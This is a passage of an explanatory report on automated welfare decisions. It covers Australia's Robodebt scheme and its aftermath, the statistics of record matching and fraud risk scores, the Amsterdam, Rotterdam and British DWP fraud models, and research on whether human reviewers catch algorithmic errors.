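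The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom Holmes had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because too little of the evidence would be admissible at a criminal trial.

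People who took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against government decisions, could get a ruling that averaging was not a valid basis for a debt. Beach writes that the tribunal made numerous such decisions and the government continued averaging anyway. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level social security decisions, so other people whose debts were calculated the same way were unlikely to learn of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the significant decisions and having the department alert its senior officers to them. An appeal could correct one person's debt, but the department applied the same unlawful rule to hundreds of thousands of people who never appealed.

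Holmes thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017, when its unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent. In its response, the Australian Government counts 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards, so most of the people the scheme targeted were reviewed after that point.

The debts did serious harm. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Ms C, another of Glenn's cases, told the minister in a January 2017 email that she had lost a job because of the stress and was having suicidal thoughts. She had been billed $4,386.09 and had agreed to pay $500 at once and $80 a week. Two weeks later, staff recalculated the debt as $507.55.

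Alan Tudge, the human services minister from February 2016, used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. Holmes called this an abuse of power.

### Why the data-matching rules didn't stop it

Australia passed a data-matching law, the *Data-matching Program (Assistance and Tax) Act 1990*, two years after the United States did. It governs one program, in which benefit agencies and the tax office use tax file numbers to compare records. An agency in that program must send the person details of the information and give them time to reply before it cuts a benefit or recovers an overpayment.

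Robodebt ran outside the 1990 Act. The department told Glenn that it had obtained the tax data under its general powers in social security law and had followed the government's voluntary guidelines on data matching. Under those guidelines, an agency writes a protocol describing the match and how it will use the results. Unlike the Act, the guidelines were not binding.

A duty to give notice would probably have changed little by itself, since the department was already sending letters. An accurate protocol might have mattered more. The Royal Commission found that the existing protocol did not describe how the department actually used the tax data, according to Public Accountant's *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges*. The tax office may disclose people's records only for certain purposes, such as administering social security law. Its officers couldn't be satisfied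 that a disclosure was for that purpose unless the department told them what it would do with the records. The commission therefore saw "a serious question" about whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully.

It recommended that the government take legal advice on the whole exchange between the two agencies and review their agreements and protocols. This was sensible because the match itself may have worked much as it always had, and Glenn was satisfied that the matching process had not changed since the earlier manual system. An auditor who tested only whether the computer had linked the right people would have missed the main fault, which came after the match, when the department treated a yearly income total as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

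### The Amato orders and the class actions

Deanna Amato had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a student benefit. The department averaged her pay over the whole year, much as in the simplified example. She challenged the debt in the Federal Court. On November 27, 2019, the court declared the department's demand invalid because the averaged figures could not establish that she owed the money. It also declared the 10 percent penalty and the seizure of her tax refund invalid.

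The government agreed to these orders, so it never had to defend averaging at trial. Two months earlier, the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, had told it that aspects of averaging broke the law. Earlier in November, the government had announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what people had paid. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologized that June.

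A class action had begun in November 2019. Its lead applicant was Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than $14,000, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of $112 million. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that this covered interest on the money the government had taken and the lawyers' costs. The applicants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but didn't yet have documents showing what officials had known.

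The Royal Commission published thousands of documents. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked to appeal against the settlement so that they could sue for misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have to prove that officials knew of, or were recklessly indifferent to, both the unlawfulness of their actions and the likely harm. The government settled in 2025, before the court heard the appeal. It agreed to pay $475 million in compensation, up to $13.5 million in legal costs and up to $60 million to administer the payments, on top of the first settlement.

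Beach approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average payment would be around $3,500 after the litigation funder takes $35 million. People from whom the government collected more than they owed can take a fixed $1,750 without giving evidence. Those who paid nothing, or owed at least as much as they paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If a debt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who became mentally ill as a result can claim. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, lists October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones.

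The settlement pays nothing to people who answered the letter with their real earnings and received a debt based on those earnings. This exclusion is consistent with the legal fault, because the government was entitled to ask about a discrepancy and to recover an overpayment shown by real fortnightly figures. Some of the people excluded objected, understandably, since they had gone through the same ordeal.

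### What Australia has changed

The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to get it reviewed and a plain-language account of how the process works, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems for accuracy of design, fairness and bias. For debts, it recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovery and, where the law allows, holding off collection while a person disputes the amount.

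In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and Parliament revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that advises on how government makes decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and on cooperation with the Ombudsman are now in effect.

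As of early December 2026, however, Parliament has not passed a general law on automated decisions. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (Attorney-General's Department, 2025) summarizes a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government again assigned the Attorney-General to develop a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On September 7 Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill to carry out the commission's two main recommendations on automation. Chaney (2026) says it would require agencies to tell people when they had used automation and to let staff override the computer. The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was still consulting on its own version.

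Some narrower rules apply in the meantime. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials who commission new legislation that a computer system needs express legal authority to make a decision under an Act. Parliament has also amended the privacy law so that, from December 10, 2026, organizations it covers must describe in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that significantly affect people. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from OAIC, the national privacy regulator, sought views on how this should work. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* reviewed 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only 17 percent disclosed that they did so.

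Neither rule would probably have stopped Robodebt. Ms H would not have learned from a sentence in a privacy policy that the department counted her as working at business M for seven months after she left. Express authority for a computer to calculate debts would not have made averaging lawful, because the 1991 Act already required the calculation to use each fortnight's income, whoever did it. An outside auditor with access to the business rules would have had a better chance of stopping the scheme, since the fault was visible in the formula.

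## Verifying a probability instead of a record

The systems in Michigan and Australia produced definite figures, such as a person's earnings in a particular week or fortnight, which a payslip could disprove. Statistical programs often produce less definite results, such as a probabilistic link between two records, an estimate of a tenant's income, or a risk score. An official can verify the link or the income estimate in much the same way as a wage record. A risk score doesn't identify anything for the official to confirm, so an agency can properly use it only to choose whom to investigate.

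### Whether two records belong to one person

In the earlier example, Maria Gomez in a benefit file and M. Gomes in a wage file have the same date of birth but different streets. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics bureau, published the standard method for such cases in 1969.

The method needs two probabilities for each field. One, called *m*, is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person. It is less than 1 because clerks mistype and people move. The other, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to different people. When a field agrees, the program divides *m* by *u* to find how much more likely that agreement is for one person than for two. When a field disagrees, it divides 1 − *m* by 1 − *u*. The logarithm of this ratio (to base 2) is the field's weight, and the program adds up the weights.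 With invented numbers, the calculation for Maria Gomez looks like this:

| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname, allowing for spelling | Agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Date of birth | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.00005 | 19,000 | 14.2 |
| Street | Disagrees | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.30 | −1.7 |

The total is 19, which means that this pattern is about 500,000 times more likely if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two. The probability of a match also depends on how many records the program searched. If the wage file covers a million people and exactly one of them is Maria Gomez, the odds that any given record is hers start at about one to a million. Multiplying by 500,000 brings them to roughly one to two, or a probability of 34 percent. If the program had searched only the 10,000 wage records from her town, the same total would give a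 probability of 98 percent.

Adding the weights also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently of each other, which isn't always true. Twins who live together share a surname, a birth date and a street. Their records would total about 30, far more than Maria Gomez's, although they belong to two people.

Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cutoffs. The program links pairs of records that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves the rest to a clerk. They proved that, for any chosen pair of error rates, this leaves the clerk as few cases as possible. But an agency that wants to cut a benefit should also verify the pairs above the upper cutoff, since some of them would match one twin's record to the other's.

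The official can verify the match because the question of whose record it is has a definite answer. The employer can give M. Gomes's first name and previous address, and Maria Gomez can say whether she ever worked there. The official needs evidence that the program hasn't already used, because comparing the same two birth dates again adds no information. After the official settles whose record it is, the agency still has to verify the wages.

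### Estimated incomes and households

A model might estimate that the tenant in the rent example earns $3,100 a month, based on her occupation and neighborhood. Nobody holds a record of that figure, so the official can't ask a source agency whether it is correct. But the tenant's payslips show her real income, and if they come to $2,700 a month, that figure replaces the estimate. The Matching Act's questions about the amount, the period and whether she had access to the money apply as they would to a bank balance.

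Income estimates need to be checked even if they are usually close. If a typical error is $400 and help with rent stops at an income of $3,000, an estimate of $3,100 doesn't show whether a person's income is over the limit. Robodebt's averaged income was a crude estimate of this kind, and the department treated it as a fact.

Some estimates are harder to check, such as whether two people live together as a couple. The answer depends partly on how they share bills and housework, so officials may disagree even when they have all the evidence. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has piloted models for Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. The models cover people living together, self-employment, savings and housing, so staff who receive a flag from one of them at least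 know which fact to check.

### What a risk score leaves to check

Suppose the housing agency has only a risk score of 0.8 for the tenant. An official could check that the inputs were right, for example that she did send in two forms late, and could rerun the model to see whether it gives 0.8 again. Both checks could succeed even if she had received exactly what she was due.

The statement "this tenant received too much" is also either true or false, and the score can be seen as an estimate of it. But the statement doesn't include an amount, a period or a reason, so it gives the agency none of the "specific information" that the Matching Act requires it to confirm. To find any, the official has to examine the tenant's income, savings and household from the beginning.

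If the official then finds unreported wages of $3,900, the agency can verify those wages, tell her about them and wait for her reply. By that point it no longer needs the score. If the official finds nothing, the agency has no grounds for cutting her help, even with a score of 0.8.

### The arithmetic of false flags

Suppose an agency pays 1,000,000 people and overpays 1 percent of them, or 10,000. Its model flags 80 percent of the overpaid people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990,000. This gives 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 false ones. The precision is therefore 8,000 out of 57,500, or about 14 percent, which means that roughly six out of seven flagged people were not overpaid.

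A vendor could still truthfully advertise that the model classified 95 percent of all recipients correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99 percent of them.

This is the same calculation as for unanswered letters. The odds that a person was overpaid are 1 to 99 before the flag. The model flags overpaid people 16 times as often as others (80 percent divided by 5 percent), so the odds after the flag are 16 to 99.

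A higher threshold improves the precision but misses more overpayments, as these invented percentages show:

| Threshold | Share of overpaid people flagged | Share of others flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 20% | 9,500 | 198,000 | 5% |
| As in the example | 80% | 5% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| High | 50% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | 67% |

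Even at the highest threshold, a third of the flagged people owe nothing, and the agency misses 8,000 of the 10,000 overpayments.

The base rate matters just as much, and it differs widely between programs. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives official estimates that overpayments made up 0.2 percent of spending on the British State Pension in 2025–26 and 8.5 percent of spending on Universal Credit. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) cites an improper payment rate of 36 percent for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, an American emergency program.

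These rates count money, not people, but they show how much programs differ. If the same shares of people were overpaid, a model that caught 80 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would have a precision of 3 percent for the State Pension, 60 percent for Universal Credit, and 90 percent for the pandemic program. An agency therefore can't assume a model will be as precise in its own program as it was in another.

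### Why a calibrated score doesn't settle one case

A score is well calibrated if it matches how often what it predicts is true. Of 100 tenants with a score of 0.8, about 80 would have received too much. Calibration is useful, but the agency still can't tell from the score which of the 100 owe nothing.

Two perfectly calibrated models can also give the same person different scores. One model might use the tenant's record of late forms and place her in a group where 80 percent received too much. Another might also use her type of employer and place her in a group where 30 percent did. Both could be perfectly calibrated, because each score would match the rate in its group. A model that gave everyone in the earlier example a score of 0.01 would be calibrated too, but useless for telling them apart.

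The label "high risk" can also mislead. In the example with 14 percent precision, the average calibrated score among flagged people is 0.14. These people are at higher risk than other recipients, but most of them have done nothing wrong.

### Labels from past investigations

Developers usually take the labels for their training cases from past investigations, and agencies rarely choose whom to investigate at random.

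Two districts might each have 10,000 recipients, 5 percent of whom are overpaid. Officials investigate 2,000 people in the north and 500 in the south, and find 100 and 25 overpayments. If the developers label everyone else as correctly paid, the north appears to have four times the south's overpayment rate. The model then gives northerners higher scores, the agency sends more investigators north, and their findings seem to confirm the pattern.

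Training only on people whom the agency investigated avoids that mistake but can lead to another. Investigators pick suspicious cases, so overpayments will look far more common in the training data than they are. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model trained on cases of which more than half were labeled "investigation worthy", although staff flagged only about 7 percent of people under the city's ordinary process.

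A label may also record only an official's opinion. Amsterdam admitted that its labeling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would have learned that bias, and a test against the same labels would have counted it as accuracy. An agency can get better labels by fully investigating a random sample. This also helps it measure the error rate of the whole system.

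### Investigation as a burden

An investigation can harm someone even if the agency never changes their benefit. Lighthouse Reports notes that Amsterdam's investigators can ask for bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and that people have found these investigations stressful or even traumatic.

The Matching Act offers little protection here. Its verification and notice duties apply to cuts and other adverse actions, and a request for three months of bank statements probably isn't one. In the example with a million recipients, the agency could question all 49,500 wrongly flagged people without owing any of them verification or notice. A stronger duty to verify wouldn't solve this, because agencies verify by investigating.

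The agency can reduce the burden by raising the threshold or by starting with the least intrusive check. If the tenant's employer confirms her reported wages by phone, nobody needs to visit her home.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam formerly used a model to score welfare recipients for fraud. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes how recipients could fare worse if they spoke limited Dutch or seemed shy to a social worker. They did not know whether they were on the resulting list, or why. It's hard to imagine what evidence a recipient could use to dispute a social worker's impression that she seemed shy, whereas a tenant can dispute a wage record with a payslip.

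van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that the model's biases fell disproportionately on migrant mothers in deprived areas. They argue that the city could have spotted this before using it by looking closely at the categories it contained. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

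Amsterdam tried much harder to be fair. Its model, Smart Check, scored new welfare applications. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, the model used information about applicants' homes, income, assets and previous benefits. None of its 15 inputs directly recorded gender, ethnic background or other legally protected characteristics. The city also chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect.

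If an application scored above 0.56, an enforcement officer checked whether it needed investigating. A second officer then investigated, and someone in another department made the decision. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a larger share of those it investigated.

Amsterdam first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Leaving nationality out of the inputs had not prevented these differences, because other inputs can correlate with it.

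Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depends on the measure of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who didn't need investigating | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those who didn't need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

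A flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong, so the Dutch fared worse on that measure. But a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was much more likely to be flagged. Both can be true because the labels marked about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't treat the groups equally on every measure. If caseworkers' prejudices caused some of the difference in the labels, it isn't clear what equal treatment would look like in these figures.

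The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. This spreads needless investigations evenly, which makes sense if the main worry is the burden of investigation. The developers reweighted the training cases by the applicant's nationality and label, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared.

The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city used the model on real applications for about three months in mid-2023. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, and investigators were barely more likely than before to find applications that needed their attention. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the model. The register lists Smart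 Check as out of use, although the entry still describes it as better than staff at judging which applications to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose half of the training cases needed investigating, but only 7 percent of real applications did. Correcting for that difference alone turns a score of 0.56 into a probability of about 9 percent. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

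### Universal Credit advances in Britain

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests since 2021–22. *DWP: Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's entry in a British register of algorithms, describes the model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. The department trained the model on the outcomes of past requests.

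The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. Staff don't see the score, and the department mixes in requests from a control group so that they can't assume every case is suspicious. Whether such precautions work depends on how reviewers behave, but hiding the score at least prevents anyone from citing it as evidence.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness analysis, covers April 2024 to March 2025, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. The analysis found the model 2.9 times more effective than a random sample at identifying advances that staff then judged fraudulent.

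The department says it built the sample from low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this meant half the sample was high risk, the model could hardly have done more than twice as well as the sample. The department therefore probably sampled the same fraction of each group, or adjusted the results afterwards.

A ratio of 2.9 isn't enough to calculate the model's precision, and the department withholds figures on how often it uses the model. It estimates that fraud and error in advances came to between nothing and £60 million, or at most 7.5 percent of the money. If the share of fraudulent requests was similar, the precision would be no more than about 22 percent. This rough upper limit suggests that most of the people the model refers are honest.

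The analysis also compares groups. In the table, 1 means the same likelihood as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that staff refused a referred request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
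| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be referred, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

The department treats a disparity as acceptable if both figures are higher or both are lower for a group, since the model's referrals may then reflect real differences in fraud. The department adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate for a group doesn't mean that its genuine members commit more fraud. The model did badly on this test for people over 44, whom it referred more often but less accurately. The department promised to retrain it but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using it.

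Staff refused about the same share of referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to have a request referred and then approved, so by Amsterdam's measure the result for them is worse than the similar refusal rates suggest.

The accuracy measure is itself a problem because the department counts a referral as correct whenever staff refuse the advance, even if they wrongly refuse an honest claimant. The department also had enough data to test only one legally protected characteristic, age. An earlier internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

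In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) relies partly on classified information from the department that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor. Leaving nationality out of the risk factors doesn't rule out indirect effects. Amsterdam's first model was also biased by nationality, even though nationality wasn't among its inputs.

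The burden on honest claimants appears to be fairly small, and it is much lighter than that of a home visit. When staff approved a high-risk request, the median delay was one day, the same as for other fraud checks. Requests that no check had flagged were typically paid the same day. A one-day delay can matter to someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money, and up to half of the claimants whose high-risk requests were approved may have waited longer.

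The direct benefit is small as well. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, reports in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff refused about 7,000 requests over three years because of the model, saving less than £5 million. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the model scores almost a million requests a year. On these figures, roughly one in 400 of the requests it scores is refused because of its referrals.

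Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole prevented far more fraud. In 2020, auditors reported around 100,000 fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. The department credits the model with contributing to the fall since then. The model may have deterred some fraudsters, but its direct savings are too small to show that it was a major cause.

Britain seems likely to use more of these models. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted one in use and four in development or testing. In October 2026 the government told Parliament that the department doesn't use machine learning to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The advances model is consistent with that answer because it sends requests to ordinary staff first. A month later,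 IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a test of a model that picks existing claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

### Payment checks in the United States

American agencies have greatly expanded their fraud checks in 2026, but it is less clear how much they rely on learned models. The main system is the Treasury Department's Do Not Pay, which draws on a collection of data sources. An agency or state sends Treasury details of the people or organizations it is about to pay, and Treasury flags those that appear to have a higher risk of fraud. Bracken (2026), in *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is ‘all about prevention’ and collaboration*, reports that 4 percent of government programs had fully signed up in 2025 and participation had reached 99 percent by October 2026.

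How an agency should handle such a flag depends on what produced it. If the flag comes from a record, such as a report that the payee has died, staff can check whether the report is true and concerns the right person. If it comes from a model because the payee resembles past fraudsters, staff have a reason to look further but nothing yet to verify. When Treasury's Justin Marsico described the system to an industry forum, he did not say whether it uses a learned model.

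Treasury also checks bank accounts for the Social Security Administration. When someone changes the account that receives a person's benefits, Social Security asks Treasury whether the new one looks legitimate. Marsico said this had stopped tens of millions of dollars in fraud and kept recipients from losing payments they live on. A duty to verify is easier to meet here, because staff can ask the recipient whether the account is theirs.

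*AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) quotes Chad Bungard of the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General as saying that the government is "looking towards AI to fight fraud". If that office matched two files during an authorized audit and ran a model on the result, the Matching Act's exemption for inspectors general would cover the match.

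### The case for scores

An agency that can't investigate everyone has to choose whom to investigate, and the alternatives to a score may be worse. In the example with a million recipients, the model found 8,000 overpayments by flagging 57,500 people. To find as many by random selection, the agency would have to investigate about 800,000 people, 792,000 of whom would owe nothing. Checking everyone is no less burdensome. Until the British model and other automated controls were introduced, every Universal Credit claimant had to attend a face-to-face appointment before getting an advance.

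Staff who choose cases by judgment can also be biased. Under Amsterdam's ordinary process, women were more likely than men to be wrongly investigated. An agency can test a model on old cases before it affects anyone, as Amsterdam did, which is harder to do with a caseworker's judgment. And if a score helps staff catch a mistaken payment before it goes out, the recipient doesn't have to pay it back.

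These are good reasons to use scores for choosing cases, provided that the model chooses better. The British model's 2.9-fold advantage over random selection means that staff could find the same amount of fraud with about a third as many checks. Smart Check had almost no advantage over Amsterdam's staff. An agency may also use a better model to investigate more people instead of sparing honest ones. Adopting the model that the department was testing in November 2026 would benefit honest claimants only if it led to fewer needless reviews than the current method.

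## People and second models as verifiers

An agency that uses risk scores to pick cases still has to check each one before it cuts anyone's benefit. An official or a second computer model can do this check. Michigan's MiDAS system made many fraud findings without staff involvement, but adding human review to such a system helps only if the reviewer catches the computer's mistakes. A second check adds very little if it fails in the same cases as the first.

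### The chance that two checks fail together

Suppose a computer gets 5 percent of cases wrong, and so does the official who reviews them. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same case 0.25 percent of the time (5 percent of 5 percent), or in about 250 cases out of 100,000.

Usually the errors are related. Call the two error rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between the errors r. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checks fail in exactly the same cases. Then:

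chance that both are wrong = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If each check scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, the correlation between the scores is the joint error rate minus e₁e₂, divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(e₁(1 − e₁)) and √(e₂(1 − e₂)).

With both error rates at 5 percent and a correlation of 0.5, the second term is 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.4 percent. The computer and the official are then both wrong in about 2.6 percent of cases, or 2,625 in 100,000, more than ten times as many as if their errors were unrelated. The computer gets 5,000 of the 100,000 cases wrong. An official whose errors were unrelated would catch 4,750 of these, but this one catches 2,375. The official is still right in 95 percent of all cases, so testing only the official's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

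Training the official to make half as many errors, with the same correlation, would lower the joint rate to about 1.8 percent. Halving the correlation instead would lower it to 1.4 percent. An agency may therefore gain more by using a different kind of check than by improving the one it has.

Shared records are the most obvious cause of correlated errors. If an employer reports the wrong wage, the error will mislead both a model that uses the wage file and a caseworker who looks at the same file. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind in Dutch benefits, where a program called Avola advises caseworkers, who make the final decision. The program relies on an outdated record, the caseworker doesn't notice, and an eligible person is refused. Staff of an ombudsman had raised outdated data as a possible problem.

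A reviewer who sees the score first may also start from it and look for reasons to agree. A second model trained on similar data can repeat the first one's errors without seeing its output. If past investigators wrongly labeled many people with irregular wages as overpaid, both models will learn to flag such people. Some cases are also hard, so anyone who reviews them is more likely to get them wrong.

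### What reviewers do with wrong advice

People show automation bias when they follow a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. They may act on a false alarm, or miss a problem because the computer raised no alarm. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is ignoring good advice, often after seeing the computer make a mistake.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often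 overrode recommendations based on risk scores, but typically for the worse, by detaining defendants who were recommended for release.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a review of clinical studies, which found that wrong advice from a computer made a wrong clinical judgment 26 percent more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An agency creates the same incentive if its staff can approve a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

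But some researchers looked for automation bias in government work and didn't find it. In two experiments, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers later repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this ethnic pattern. The ethnic pattern may have been absent because a scandal over childcare benefits had just made officials wary of discrimination. These experiments compared algorithmic advice with human advice, so they don't show that people resist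 bad advice in general.

### The child-welfare evidence

The best evidence that officials can catch a computer's errors comes from an accident with a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. The workers decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. If a child's score for the risk of being placed outside the home reached 18, the tool labeled the call a "mandatory screen-in", which a worker could reject only with a supervisor's approval.

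For a time, a software fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, often zeros where a family had a history, so some workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

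Workers screened in 66 percent of the calls that the tool labeled mandatory and rejected the rest, about a third, even though rejecting them required approval. The rate was 57 percent for calls labeled mandatory by mistake. The difference was larger when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The findings of the investigators who then visited the families mostly supported the workers' decisions. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

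These workers clearly didn't accept the scores automatically, but they did much worse when a family's score was too high, which is the error most like wrongly flagging a benefits recipient. They still investigated more than half of the calls wrongly labeled mandatory, and below the highest range of scores they showed no strong tendency to discount an inflated score. A score or label counts as wrong here if it differs from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs, and even the corrected score could be a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

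De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers did as well as they did, but suggest plausible reasons. The workers could hear the allegation and open the original records, so they could see a family's history even when the model's inputs showed a zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired later might never acquire that skill, and an agency that cuts training because it has a model could slowly lose its ability to check the model.

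Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in another American county with a randomized trial of 4,681 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up a score for a random share of the families, and they did so in at least 73 percent of decisions about those families. Children in these families later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups.

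The teams' notes suggest that the score summarized a family's history and left more time to discuss recent changes. The teams didn't simply investigate the high scorers. The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead used the data to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, and found that workers with the tool probably did better.

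### Why the findings conflict

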